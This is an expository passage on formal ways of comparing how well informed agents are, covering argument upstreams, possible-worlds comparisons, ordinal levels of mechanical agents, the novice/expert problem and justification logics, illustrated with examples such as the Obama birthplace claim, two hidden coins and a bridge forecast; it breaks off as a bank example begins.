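Once the agents share a stock of arguments, the simplest comparison is the inclusion test, the strict definition on which X is better informed than Y only if X knows every argument that Y knows. A single private observation can stop the test from ranking two agents. Suppose a climatologist knows ten thousand arguments about the climate and a neighbour knows three of them. The test ranks the climatologist higher. Then the neighbour reads 31 degrees on a garden thermometer that nobody else has looked at, and gains an argument the climatologist lacks, about how warm the summer is. The test no longer ranks the two, even though the neighbour still lacks 9,997 of the climatologist's arguments.

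Inclusion would be rare even without private observations. Suppose there are twenty arguments, and two agents, X and Y, each know any given argument with a probability of one half, independently of everything else. For each argument there are four equally likely cases, and inclusion fails only when Y knows the argument and X does not. The chance that X knows everything Y knows is therefore (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

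### The upstream of an argument

The neighbour's thermometer has no bearing on most questions about the climate, so one could ignore it when comparing the two on those questions. Caminada and Sakama's upstream criterion does this. The upstream of an argument A in a framework is the smallest set that meets two requirements:

- A is in the set;
- if an argument is in the set, so is every argument that attacks it.

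The upstream of A consists of A, the arguments that attack A, the arguments that attack those, and so on. X is at least as informed as Y about A if upstream_Y(A) ⊆ upstream_X(A), where each upstream comes from the agent's own framework. The comparison applies to agents who know A.

The criterion covers only arguments upstream of A because no others can affect A's status. Whether A is in depends on the labels of its attackers, which depend on the labels of their attackers, and so on. Logicians call this property directionality, and it holds for complete labellings. The criterion is also a natural way to spell out an idea that Caminada stated in 2018, that a belief is more justified when it rests on a superset of the relevant arguments.

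The criterion stops irrelevant private observations from making two reasoners incomparable, but relevant ones still can. Suppose the question is whether the sea will rise. If the thermometer reading attacks nothing in that debate, the climatologist again ranks above the neighbour. If the reading attacks something upstream and the climatologist has not heard of the reading, the two remain incomparable.

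Comparing reasoners by whether one's upstream contains the other's satisfies all three conditions on a ranking. If Y's framework is part of X's, then X knows every argument and every attack that Y knows. Each step in building Y's upstream is also a step in building X's, so X's upstream contains Y's, and the inclusion condition holds. Reflexivity holds because every set is a subset of itself. Transitivity holds because if one set is part of a second, and the second is part of a third, the first is part of the third.

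### A claim from an unreliable channel

Caminada and Sakama then give an example in which the criterion ranks two agents the wrong way round. The universal framework is a chain of five arguments, E → D → C → B → A. Their illustration of D is a claim that Barack Obama was not born in the United States, because a presenter on Fox News says so. E is that the channel is not a reliable source, so the presenter's word does not show that the claim is true. They leave the other three arguments abstract, but we can fill them in:

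- A: Obama could lawfully be president, because he met the age and residence requirements and was a citizen by birth.
- B: Obama was not a citizen by birth, because his father was a foreigner.
- C: The father's nationality makes no difference, because Obama was born in the United States, and that is enough.

Gina, who is agent I in the paper, knows A, B, C and E. She doesn't watch the channel and has never heard D, but she has read several studies of how often the channel is wrong. Hugo, agent II, knows A, B, C and D. He watches the channel and has never read the studies.

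| Agent | E | D | C | B | A | Upstream of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | in | – | in | out | in | {A, B, C} |
| Hugo | – | in | out | in | out | {A, B, C, D} |
| Someone who knows all five | in | out | in | out | in | {A, B, C, D, E} |

Gina accepts that Obama could be president, and Hugo rejects it. Hugo's upstream contains all of Gina's plus one more argument, so he is strictly better informed by the criterion. Yet Gina's position would survive if the two pooled their arguments, and she would win a debate between them.

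Gina knows as many arguments as Hugo does, but E is missing from her upstream. The only path from E to A runs through D, which she hasn't heard, so in her framework E attacks nothing. Under the criterion, her studies of the channel are as irrelevant to the question as the neighbour's thermometer. They would be relevant only to someone who knows that the channel has reported on Obama's birth.

If Gina watched the channel for one evening and heard the claim, she would reject it immediately, and her opinion of A would stay the same. But her upstream would grow from three arguments to five, and she would move from below Hugo to above him. The gap can also be much wider. Suppose the channel broadcasts a hundred different stories about where Obama was born, each attacking C, and Hugo has seen them all. His upstream now has 103 arguments and Gina's still has three, although her one argument about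 the channel counters all hundred stories.

The picnic example contains a smaller case of this kind. Ann knows the rainy forecast, and Ben knows only that the weather service has withdrawn it. Ann's upstream for the picnic is {A, B}, while Ben's is {A}, since the news of the withdrawal attacks nothing he knows. The criterion therefore ranks Ann above Ben, although she is relying on a forecast that he knows is out of date.

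### Credit for what one can discount

Marking Hugo down for having heard D would be the wrong way to fix this. Iris knows only A, B and C. Hugo's framework contains hers, so by the inclusion condition he must rank at least as high as she does. That is reasonable, because Hugo at least knows that somebody disputes where Obama was born. The flaw in the upstream criterion is that it ranks Gina and Iris equally. Both have the upstream {A, B, C} and currently accept A, but Iris would change her mind if she turned on the television, and Gina would not.

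Gina should therefore get credit for being able to discount D, and should not be penalized for not having heard it. To capture this, we can say that an agent covers an argument if the agent knows it or knows a decisive reply to it. A decisive reply is an attacking argument that nothing in the universal framework attacks. X is then at least as informed as Y on A if X covers every argument Y knows that is upstream of A in the universal framework. Gina covers all four of Hugo's arguments, because E is a decisive reply to D. Hugo does not cover E, so Gina ranks strictly above him. Ben likewise ranks above Ann.

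An agent who has a decisive reply to an argument loses nothing by not having heard the argument, because the agent would label it out, and an argument that is out changes no other label. The definition also satisfies the three conditions. Inclusion and reflexivity hold because agents cover whatever they know. For transitivity, suppose X covers what Y knows, Y covers what Z knows, and Z knows some argument z. If Y knows z, then X covers it. Otherwise Y knows a decisive reply to z, which X must cover. Since nothing attacks that reply, X can cover it only by knowing it, so X also covers z.

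The word "decisive" makes this definition very strict. If any argument attacks E, even one that other arguments easily defeat, Gina loses her credit for E. But if any reply counted, the comparison would no longer be transitive. Suppose three agents all know A in the chain x → y → z → A, and the first also knows x, the second y, and the third z. The first can reply to the second, and the second to the third, but the first has no reply to the third. Instead, x defends z by defeating its attacker, y.

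There are good reasons to be strict, since people often dismiss inconvenient news by calling the source unreliable. E undermines only the inference from the presenter's word to the truth of the claim. It is no evidence that Obama was born in the United States, and it wouldn't entitle Gina to ignore a hospital record from another country, which would be a separate argument. Even her complaint about the channel might be open to rebuttal, since the studies she read could be out of date, or the channel could have a poor record on economics but a good one on biography.

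An outside assessor can't apply either definition directly. As Caminada and Sakama point out, comparing upstreams requires access to what each agent has stored, and the definition based on coverage also requires the universal framework. The pension fund's trustees could ask both consultants to write down every consideration that bears on the fund's future. But if Gina and Hugo did the same for Obama, Hugo would produce the longer list. Gina would have no reason to mention the studies of the channel, because she wouldn't know that anyone had relied on it.

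## Comparing what each can rule out in the case of two hidden coins

One consultant has a long note about the pension fund and the other has two short ones. Their files have no sentence in common, but the consultants know the same things, since both can rule out that the fund is in surplus and that its members are dying younger. We can therefore compare people by the possibilities their information excludes, however they have written it down. Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief, has worked with possibilities since the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962).

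### Knowledge as a set of possibilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains the idea with the example of Zoe, who cannot see into a yard that may or may not contain a hen and may or may not contain a dog. This makes four possible worlds, or ways things could be. In fact there is a hen and no dog. The hen clucks all the time and Zoe has good hearing, so she can rule out the two worlds without a hen. The dog never barks, so she cannot rule out either of the other two, one with only a hen and one with both animals. She knows that there is a hen because this is true in both remaining worlds, but she does not know whether there is a dog because they differ about that.

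An agent in world w knows a sentence if it is true in every world the agent considers possible in w. X knows at least as much as Y in w, written X ≽ Y, if R_X(w) ⊆ R_Y(w), where R_X(w) is the set of worlds X considers possible in w. This means that Y also considers possible every world that X does. A neighbour who can see the yard considers only one world possible, and so knows more than Zoe.

This removes the problem of wording, because the long note and the two short ones leave the same worlds open. It also covers knowledge that is hard to put into words, because the set of worlds exists whether or not a formula can describe it. Baltag and Smets (2020), in *Learning What Others Know*, point out that stating everything an agent knows can take a huge formula, and that in some languages no formula can express it.

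Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi introduced this comparison for single agents in *Knowing More* (2009). Their operator expresses only that X knows at least as much as Y in the current world. Logicians could already adopt "whatever Y knows, X knows" as an axiom, but an axiom holds in every world. *Reasoning about local properties in modal logic*, a 2011 paper by the same three logicians, explains that everybody would then know that X knows all that Y knows, this would always be true, and nobody could ever tell Y anything that X did not already know.

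Comparing worlds is slightly stricter than comparing known sentences. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a case with two worlds in which exactly the same sentences are true. An agent who can rule out one of them knows no more sentences than an agent who can rule out neither, but still ranks higher by the comparison of worlds. The difference matters only when the language cannot describe what the higher-ranked agent has noticed.

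### Three people and a box

*Comparing Knowledge* (Baltag and Smets, 2025) gives an example in which the ranking changes from world to world. A closed box contains a penny and a quarter. Someone who has looked inside tells Alice which side of the penny is up, Bob which side of the quarter is up, and Charles whether the two coins match. All three know what kind of information each received, and all have heard an announcement that the coins are not both tails.

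The three remaining worlds are HH, HT and TH, with the penny listed first. If the penny shows heads, Alice cannot tell HH from HT. If it shows tails, the quarter must show heads, so she knows the state of both coins. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

| Coins | Alice considers possible | Bob considers possible | Charles considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | HH, HT | HH, TH | HH |
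| HT | HH, HT | HT | HT, TH |
| TH | TH | HH, TH | HT, TH |

In TH, Alice can rule out every world that Bob can and at least one that he cannot, so she knows more than he does. In HT, Bob knows more than Alice for the same reason. In HH, Bob can rule out HT but Alice cannot, and Alice can rule out TH but Bob cannot, so the two are incomparable. In each world, exactly one of the three people knows everything, and the other two are incomparable.

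The announcement created these leads, although everybody heard it. Without it there would be a fourth world, TT, and each person would have two worlds left, the true one and another that differs from person to person, so all three would be incomparable whatever the coins showed. In the same way, two consultants can read the same press release and one can end up better informed than the other, because that one already had the information that makes the news decisive.

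A bystander who has heard the announcement and knows which kind of information each person received can fill in the whole table but still cannot tell who is better informed, because that depends on the coins. An outside assessor is in much the same position. Knowing what sort of access each expert has had is enough only when one expert is better informed in every world, as someone who had looked into the box would be.

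### Laws of the comparison

Baltag and Smets compare groups as well as individuals, as they had in 2020. A group considers a world possible only if every member does, so its set is the overlap of its members' sets. This represents what the members would know if they put all their information together. Whatever the coins show, any two of Alice, Bob and Charles would know the contents of the box after an honest talk. Four axioms govern the comparison, where X, Y and Z may be people or groups:

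- Inclusion: a group knows at least as much as any group that is part of it.
- Additivity: if X ≽ Y and X ≽ Z, then X knows at least as much as Y and Z together.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Knowledge transfer: if X ≽ Y, then X knows every sentence that Y knows.

All four follow from simple facts about sets. Additivity holds because if X's set is part of both Y's set and Z's set, it is part of their overlap. Knowledge transfer holds because a sentence true throughout Y's set is true throughout any part of it.

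The comparison also meets the three conditions on a ranking. It is clearly reflexive and transitive. It satisfies inclusion in Caminada and Sakama's sense because additional information can only rule out worlds, so someone who has all of Y's information and more ranks at least as high as Y.

Additivity fails for strict leads, because adding the same colleague to both sides can erase the lead. In TH, Alice knows more than Bob and more than Charles, but Bob and Charles together know exactly as much as she does. If Bob already works for the trustees and they can afford one more adviser, hiring Charles would make the team as well informed as hiring Alice would, even though Alice knows more than Charles. Baltag and Smets prove that if X ≽ Y, then X with any given colleagues knows at least as much as Y with the same colleagues. Hiring the better informed candidate therefore never makes the team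 less informed than hiring the other would, though it may bring no gain. When the candidates are incomparable, which of them is more useful may depend on their colleagues.

### Knowing one's own rank

If the box contains TH, Alice knows that it does, so she knows that she leads Bob. Bob considers both HH and TH possible. He would be incomparable with Alice in HH and behind her in TH, so he doesn't know that she leads. He does know that he is neither level with her nor ahead of her, since this is true in both worlds.

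In HH, neither Alice nor Bob is ahead of the other, but only Charles, who knows the contents of the box, can tell. Alice thinks Bob may be ahead of her because she cannot rule out HT, and Bob thinks Alice may be ahead of him because he cannot rule out TH.

The superior knows its rank in other cases too, provided that agents have full introspection, meaning they know what they know (positive introspection) and what they do not know (negative introspection). Van Ditmarsch and colleagues proved this for single agents in 2009 and called it surprising. Baltag and Smets made it an axiom for groups, called known superiority: if X ≽ Y, then X knows that X ≽ Y. A fully introspective agent has the same set of possibilities in every world within that set, because otherwise it could tell some of those worlds apart by checking what it knew.

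Suppose X ≽ Y. In any world that X considers possible, X's set is the same as in the actual world. Y also considers that world possible, because Y's set contains X's, so Y's set is the same there too. X ≽ Y therefore holds in every world that X considers possible, which means that X knows it.

Agents with full introspection also know when they do *not* know at least as much as somebody else, as Bob does in TH. The bystander could therefore test them by asking each of the three, "Do you know at least as much as both of the others?" Each can answer correctly, and exactly one will say yes. If that one is Alice, the bystander can infer that the box contains TH. The test works only if the experts are honest, and people who sell advice have a reason to say yes regardless.

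Inferiors can be unaware of their position. Baltag and Smets mention people whose data a hacker has copied. The hacker knows everything that was in the files, and the victim typically has no idea. But if Y knows that X ≽ Y, this fact is common knowledge between them, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. X knows whatever Y knows, so X also knows that X ≽ Y. Y knows that Y knows this, so X knows that too, and we can repeat the step indefinitely.

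### An unnoticed silence

Negative introspection is a lot to expect of anybody. People often fail to notice that they have not heard something, and then the better-informed reasoner may not know that it is better informed. Suppose nobody has announced anything about two tails. Alice has seen the penny, and a friend has promised to text Bob if the quarter shows tails. Both coins show heads, so no text arrives. If Bob were fully introspective, he would notice that he doesn't know that the quarter shows tails, and infer that it shows heads. But he doesn't notice, so he still considers all four worlds possible. Alice considers only HH and HT possible, so she knows more than he does.

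However, Alice does not know that she is better informed than Bob, because she cannot rule out HT. In that world, Bob would have received the text and would consider only HT and TT possible, which would make the two incomparable.

Alice's introspection is faultless in this example. The proof of known superiority requires the superior to know what it knows and the inferior to know what it does not know, and Bob fails the second condition. A colleague's oversight may therefore prevent an expert from telling that the colleague knows less. Baltag and Smets give an example in which neither agent has negative introspection, and the one who is ahead considers it possible that he is ahead, behind or level with the other.

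The bystander's test then fails even with honest experts, since Alice would have to answer that she isn't sure. Even without introspection, if the inferior reasoner knows that the superior one knows at least as much, then the superior one knows this too, by knowledge transfer. So when one person honestly says "she knows everything I know", that is better evidence than the other person's silence.

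### Alexander's ordinal measure

The possible-worlds comparison cannot rank mathematicians by how much mathematics they know. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so on this account every agent knows it, along with all the consequences of whatever else they know. By this measure, an actuary who has spent a month working out whether a fund's assets cover its liabilities knows no more than a colleague who has the same figures but has not started the calculation.

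Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, does distinguish agents by their mathematics. The agents are mechanical, meaning that a computer program could list everything they know. They too draw all logical consequences, but they may start from different mathematical facts. Alexander ranks them by how far they can count in the ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity: 0, 1, 2 and so on, then ω, ω + 1 and so on.

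Programs can serve as codes for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything is a code for 0. A program that prints only that program is a code for 1. A program that runs for ever and prints codes for every whole number from 0 up is a code for ω. In general, a program that prints only codes is itself a code for the smallest ordinal greater than all those whose codes it prints. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal that has a code the agent knows to be a code. If it recognises codes for 0, 1 and 2 and for nothing higher, its level is 3.

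These levels allow any two mechanical agents to be compared. They also satisfy the three conditions on a ranking, since an agent that knows everything another knows recognises at least the same codes. But as Alexander points out, an agent at a higher level may not know everything that a lower agent knows. The levels would be a poor guide for the trustees, because a specialist in ordinals who knows nothing about pensions could outrank every actuary. Alexander calls the levels a measure of intelligence and compares them with IQ scores, which rank one person above another even though the lower scorer may be cleverer in some respects.

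The measure is mainly used in the theorem that if agent X *totally endorses* agent Y and knows the general rule about codes, then X has a higher level than Y. X totally endorses Y if X knows that whatever Y knows is true and also knows, for each kind of statement, a program that lists what Y knows of that kind. X therefore has a program that prints every code Y recognises, and knows that these are codes because Y is truthful. By the rule, X can infer that this program is itself a code for an ordinal greater than any that Y recognises.

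The ordinals contain no infinite descending sequence, so there cannot be an infinite chain of agents each of which totally endorses the next. Nor can an agent totally endorse itself, a result Alexander credits to the logician William Reinhardt. Alexander uses the theorem to question the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. A machine that designed another would presumably know the other's code and know that it was truthful, and would therefore have the higher level. Alexander allows that two machines might avoid this by designing a third together and hiding their parts of the code from each other. The argument does not account for speed, since its agents have unlimited time to think. It also does not cover a designer who has only tested a machine and found it reliable, because that designer does not know that everything the machine will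 ever conclude is true.

### False beliefs and uncertain ones

In all these models, whatever an agent knows is true, because the actual world is always among those it considers possible. The models therefore can't represent Hugo's belief that Obama was born abroad. If they let agents rule out the actual world by mistake, an agent could rank higher because of the mistake. Suppose both coins show heads, and somebody wrongly believes that the box contains HT. This person considers only HT possible and so ranks above Alice, who considers both HH and HT possible. Fay, who believed both biographies of Nixon, would again rank above everybody, because no world fits her contradictory beliefs, and the resulting empty set is contained in every other set. Baltag and Smets leave belief for future work, which they hope will cover "illusory superiority", a group's false belief that it is the more expert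 one. Their models also place no condition on how an agent came to rule out a world, so what an agent knows must be true but need not be justified.

The comparison covers everything an agent knows, so the garden thermometer makes the neighbour and the climatologist incomparable, as it did under the inclusion test. Baltag and Smets are working on a version for single topics. One could simply compare which answers to a question each person can rule out. In HH, Alice would then rank above Bob on the penny and below him on the quarter. But on whether the coins match, she would rank equal to the bystander, because neither can rule out either answer, even though Alice has half of the information needed and the bystander has none.

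Defeasible reasoning causes the most trouble. The rule that Quakers are normally pacifists does not rule out a Quaker who was not one, and a forecast of rain does not rule out a dry Saturday. The possible-worlds comparison ranks Ben at least as high as Ann, because he has all her information. But neither of them *knows* whether Nixon was a pacifist, and the model cannot represent that Ann's information supports one answer while Ben's is balanced between the two. When evidence makes a world less likely without excluding it, we need to compare noisy signals instead. The trustees' two consultants have little evidence of any other kind. Neither can rule out that the fund will run out of money within thirty years, or that it will last, so the possible-worlds comparison ranks them as equals on the question that matters to the trustees, however good or bad their reasons are.

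## True and justified belief in the case of a lucky layperson and an unlucky expert

One January, a town council asks whether its old road bridge will still be open at the end of the year. Karin, an engineer who has inspected the bridge for twenty years, says yes. Jonas, who knows nothing about bridges, says no, because it has thirteen arches and he thinks thirteen is unlucky. In October a cargo ship loses its steering, hits a pier and closes the bridge until spring. Jonas was right and Karin was wrong, but the council still trusts Karin's judgment about bridges over his.

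A test that looks only for true belief ranks Jonas above Karin on this question. Caminada and Sakama describe such a pair in general terms, a layperson who is right by accident and an expert who is wrong because of exceptional and unforeseen circumstances. They trace the bad verdict to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers call KT45 and KD45. Knowledge is supposed to be justified true belief, but these logics cannot represent a justification, which leaves only true belief. (Strictly, this is what one gets by adding truth to a KD45 belief, since KD45 requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent but allows them to be false.)

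Caminada and Sakama also point out that an outsider often can't test whether a belief is true. When two experts disagree about climate change forecasts, nobody can look up who is right, but one might still want some idea of who is better informed.

A defender of the truth test could reply that one question is too small a sample. Goldman (2001) defines expertise by truth in *Experts* and would still rank Karin above Jonas. In his account, experts have more true beliefs about their field than most people, or fewer false ones. They also have a substantial body of true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions. Jonas's one lucky answer matters little compared with the thousands of things Karin knows about mortar, loads and rivers.

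This reply works for Karin, but not for an expert who knows all the evidence and is still wrong about the field's main questions. Goldman says that such a person is an expert only in a weak sense, which requires thorough knowledge of the evidence and of what other researchers make of it. Informedness is closer to this weak sense than to Goldman's main definition. The reply also doesn't help the pension fund's trustees, who cannot check either consultant's thirty-year forecasts.

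Caminada and Sakama therefore propose an account of justification that does not mention truth, in which a belief is justified if it can be defended in rational discussion. In January the council could have asked both advisers for their reasons. Karin could have answered questions about corrosion, floods and heavy lorries, while Jonas could not have explained why the number of arches would be relevant. By this standard Karin was better informed in January, and the collision in October doesn't change that.

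### Finding a good informant

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig gave a reason to look for more than a true answer. He asked what people need the concept of knowledge for, and answered that it "is used to flag approved sources of information" (quoted in MacBain, 2004, *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*).

Craig imagines a small community whose members depend on each other for information. Suppose one of them wants to know whether a tiger is approaching the village. This person can't see the tiger, but can see who is at the top of a tree. Being up a tree is what Craig calls an indicator property, a property that the inquirer can detect and that reliably goes with being right about the question. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, list six things that the inquirer wants from an informant:

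- being as likely to be right as the inquirer's needs require;
- being honest;
- being able to make the inquirer believe the answer;
- being accessible here and now;
- being understandable;
- being detectable as a good informant.

In January, Karin's twenty years of inspections were a sign that she was likely to be right about bridges, and the council could detect no such sign in Jonas. Whether Karin still counts as a good informant after October depends on how Craig's conditions are stated. Kelp (2013), in *A Practical Explication of the Knowledge Rule of Informative Speech Acts*, requires the informant to tell the truth, and what Karin said was false. On Kusch and McKenna's list, the informant need only be likely to be right. The council had to choose an adviser in January, when it could judge only who was likely to be right.

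Craig's list describes a useful informant, and people can know things without being useful. In one of Craig's examples, Luigi has seen where the body is buried but won't tell. Craig explains such cases by describing how the concept of knowledge changes as communities grow. As Kelp retells it, an inquirer may now hire a detective to find the informant and an interpreter to talk to them, so it matters less whether the inquirer could do either alone. Reliability matters more, because someone who recommends an informant to strangers doesn't know how much depends on the answer, and so has to recommend people who would satisfy even a very demanding inquirer. According to Kusch and McKenna, such an inquirer will not accept luck, which is why Jonas's guess falls short of knowledge.

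The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected that Craig confuses what we want from a knower with what a knower is. When we are ill, we want a doctor whom we can recognise as one, but being recognisable is not part of being a doctor. MacBain defends Craig by arguing that he never set out to define knowledge, only to construct a practical version of the concept that keeps its main features. Dancy's distinction is still worth keeping for informedness, because an expert whom nobody can recognise may be the best informed person.

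Craig's account also raises a difficulty for Caminada and Sakama. The villagers care who is up the tree because people up trees are usually right about tigers. If justification has nothing to do with truth, it is unclear why someone who wants a true answer should prefer a defensible one. The natural response is that people who can answer objections tend to be right more often. This seems plausible for bridges, but it is an empirical claim and may be false in some fields.

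### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Telling Karin from Jonas is easy. Goldman discusses the harder case of a novice who must choose between two apparent experts and has no time to become an expert. The novice can't inspect their minds. Wang and Fujieda (2022), in *Static Knowledge vs. Dynamic Argumentation*, remark that we learn what other people know only from what they say and do, and dissecting their brains would help very little. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have.

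A novice cannot check most of the premises in an expert's argument, but may notice that one expert has a rebuttal to everything the other offers, while the other has none. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and takes it as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. However, quick, smooth answers may come from coaching. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

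Goldman uses probability theory to show when the number of experts who agree matters. Let H be a hypothesis and X(H) the event that expert X believes it. The weight of X's opinion is the ratio P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H), which compares how likely X is to believe H if it is true and if it is false. If a second expert, Y, agrees, we multiply this ratio by P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H).

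Suppose each expert believes a true hypothesis with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, and the novice starts out thinking H as likely as not. X's belief in H has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability of H to 80 per cent. If Y reached the same view independently, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, and the probability rises to about 94 per cent. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y's ratio is 1/1, and the probability stays at 80 per cent. A guru with a thousand such followers therefore gives the novice no more evidence than the guru alone. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y repeats X's opinion only four times out of ten, whether or not it is true, because Y's ratio is then 0.4/0.4.

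The novice therefore has to know how independent the experts are. Goldman thinks it is fair to assume some independence among scientists who criticise each other's work. Levy replies that scientists also constantly rely on each other, and are right to, because no one could repeat all the work their own research builds on. Telling healthy reliance from mere conformity requires knowledge of the field.

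A novice can ask other experts to rate the two experts, or look at their degrees and professional qualifications. Goldman treats these ratings and credentials as a further form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners themselves accept. Credentials are therefore no more reliable than the people who award them, and the novice has to decide whether to trust those people. In long disputes, both sides usually include people with good credentials. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of those spreading doubt about climate science.

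If only one of two experts has a reason to lie, it is sensible to trust the other more. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. But often both experts have something to gain. A whole field may also share a bias, for example if its members overstate their results to attract funding. Comparing one member with another won't reveal a bias they share.

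**Track records.** It seems that a novice would need to know the right answers to judge an expert's past ones. Goldman's solution is that a question can be hard at one time and easy later. Today only someone with astronomical training can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anybody there can look up. Luck is also a less likely explanation when a question has many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine from tens of thousands. Jonas's question had only two. Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but novices can seldom get them. A juror can't go out and research the expert witnesses, and a thirty-year forecast has no record until it is too late to be of use. (How long a record must be to show anything is a statistical matter.)

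Levy objects that a novice needs expertise to apply any of these criteria where they matter. Levy compares the novice with an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges questions in another field. If a virologist is unreliable about the economic costs of a lockdown, a person with no training can hardly be a reliable judge of a dispute between virologists and economists. Levy agrees that people use credentials, numbers and the other criteria to choose between experts. But they use them to extend the trust they already have to new people, so the method works only for those who trusted the right people to begin with.

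This is convincing for long-running disputes in which both sides have professors, funding and fluent speakers. It is less convincing in general, because the criteria do distinguish Karin from Jonas, and the council can apply them without knowing any engineering. The trustees have a harder task. Both of their consultants are qualified, both want the fee, and neither has a record of thirty-year forecasts. The trustees are left with the consultants' arguments and the opinions of other experts, the hardest kinds of evidence for a novice to judge.

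### Logics that represent reasons

Caminada and Sakama are right that KT45 and KD45 have no place for justifications, but some other logics do. One family, justification logic, has formulas of the form t:F, which mean that t is a justification for F. Artemov (2017), in *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications*, uses it to analyse Bertrand Russell's 1912 example of a man who believes that the late Prime Minister's name began with B. The belief is true, because the late Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, but the man holds it because he thinks it was Mr Balfour. Artemov compares him to someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, an incorrect method that happens to give the correct answer, 1/4.

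An ordinary modal logic with one operator for knowledge and another for justified belief can express that the sentence is true and that the man justifiably believes it but doesn't know it. But it can't express that he has ignored another, good justification. Artemov's models contain both justifications and distinguish those that an agent accepts from those that produce knowledge. In the basic system, t:F does not imply that F is true, so we can also represent Karin's justified false belief.

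Justification logic also helps with mathematics, which the possible-worlds comparison could not handle. "0 = 0" and Fermat's Last Theorem are both true in every possible world, but a proof of one is not a proof of the other. We can therefore distinguish an actuary who has done the calculation from a colleague who has only the figures. However, the person who builds the model has to specify which justifications produce knowledge. *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief* (2014) warns that this can be circular. If knowledge is true belief with an adequate justification, and "adequate" means good enough for knowledge, we have defined knowledge in terms of itself.

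Evidence logic derives what an agent may believe from its evidence. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) represents a piece of evidence as a set of possible worlds. A piece of evidence is misleading if it leaves out the actual world. Agents can combine their pieces of evidence into new ones. An agent justifiably believes P if some piece of its evidence implies P and is consistent with every other piece it has. The agent knows P if that piece of evidence is also true.

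Karin's inspections support the claim that the bridge will stay open, and nothing else she has contradicts them. Her belief is therefore justified, but it is false, so it isn't knowledge. Jonas has a justified belief about the bridge only if the thirteen arches count as evidence. If they do, they support the claim that it will close, nothing else he has contradicts them, and the bridge does close, so by the definition he knows that it will close. Applying the definition requires deciding beforehand what counts as evidence, because it tests only whether an agent's pieces of evidence fit together.

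Jonas would lose this knowledge if he read Karin's inspection reports. He would then have two contradictory pieces of evidence and could not justifiably believe either conclusion. Baltag and colleagues accept that people can lose knowledge this way, and even that a group may know less after sharing its evidence than any of its members did before. They argue that people can't separate what they know from what they merely believe, so the best they can do is share everything.

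Shi, Smets and Velázquez-Quesada (2017), in *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures*, come closest to Caminada and Sakama's proposal. They treat pieces of evidence as arguments that can attack each other, and let an agent believe only what is supported by an argument in the grounded set, which defends all its members against every attack. In their example, Tom asks his colleagues about a new animal at the zoo. Some say it is a penguin, some a pterosaur and some a bat. Two colleagues he especially trusts tell him that it can fly and that it is not a mammal. No other argument attacks these two claims, so Tom believes both. Together they imply that the animal is a pterosaur, but Tom doesn't believe that, because "it is a pterosaur" and "it is a penguin or a bat" attack each other and nothing settles which is right.

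### Defensible against whom?

Tom only has to defend his beliefs against arguments he already has, so defence is easiest for the people who know least. The picnic planner who has never heard a forecast can defend going to the park without effort. If Jonas's remark about the arches counts as an argument, it is also safe as long as he has met no objection. Caminada and Sakama give the more ordinary example of a newspaper reader who agrees with an expert about climate change. The expert knows more because the expert could defend their shared opinion against criticism the reader has never heard.

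A belief must therefore be defensible against other people's arguments. If only the arguments of the people around him counted, Jonas could become well informed by moving to a town where everyone fears the number thirteen. It would be safer to require that a belief be defensible against every valid argument, which means the whole universal framework.

But this brings back the verdict that Caminada and Sakama wanted to avoid. Suppose that in January the ship's steering gear already had a crack that would make it fail beside the bridge in October. The universal framework then contains an argument from the crack to the closing of the bridge, which defeats Karin's argument even though nobody has thought of it. Under the universal framework, Karin's position was therefore indefensible in January, for the same reason that it turned out to be false.

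The word "valid" causes a related problem. If a valid argument must start from true premises, someone has to know which premises are true before they can say what the framework contains. If any premise will do, the framework also contains Jonas's argument and every other superstition. The news channel example suggests something in between. Its premise is only that a presenter says Obama was born abroad. If a presenter does say so, the premise is true even though the conclusion is false. On this reading, truth helps determine which arguments the framework contains, though not which of them win.

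A more practical standard is to count only the arguments someone could have made at the time. This fits Staab and Caminada's remark that, until the outcome is known, critics can test a forecast only with present information. If nobody had examined the steering gear by January, Karin could have answered every objection anyone could raise, and Jonas would have failed to answer the first. The council could have approximated this standard by inviting other engineers to criticise both answers.

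Even then, the relevant information may be split between people. Perhaps a mechanic had noticed the crack but didn't know where the ship was going, while a clerk in the harbour office knew the route but had never heard of the crack. Neither had an argument against Karin's answer, but they would have had one if they had talked to each other.

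## Pooling arguments in the case of a bank near bankruptcy

The mechanic who had seen the crack and the clerk who knew the ship's route could have challenged Karin's answer if they had pooled their information. Pooling can also help compare two people who disagree. If Gina and Hugo told each other everything they know about Obama's birth, only Hugo would have to change his mind. This suggests that Gina is better informed, although Hugo ranked higher on the upstream criterion.

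Staab and Caminada built a test on this idea in 2009. Their example has three people with opinions about a bank named Hortis, and three arguments:

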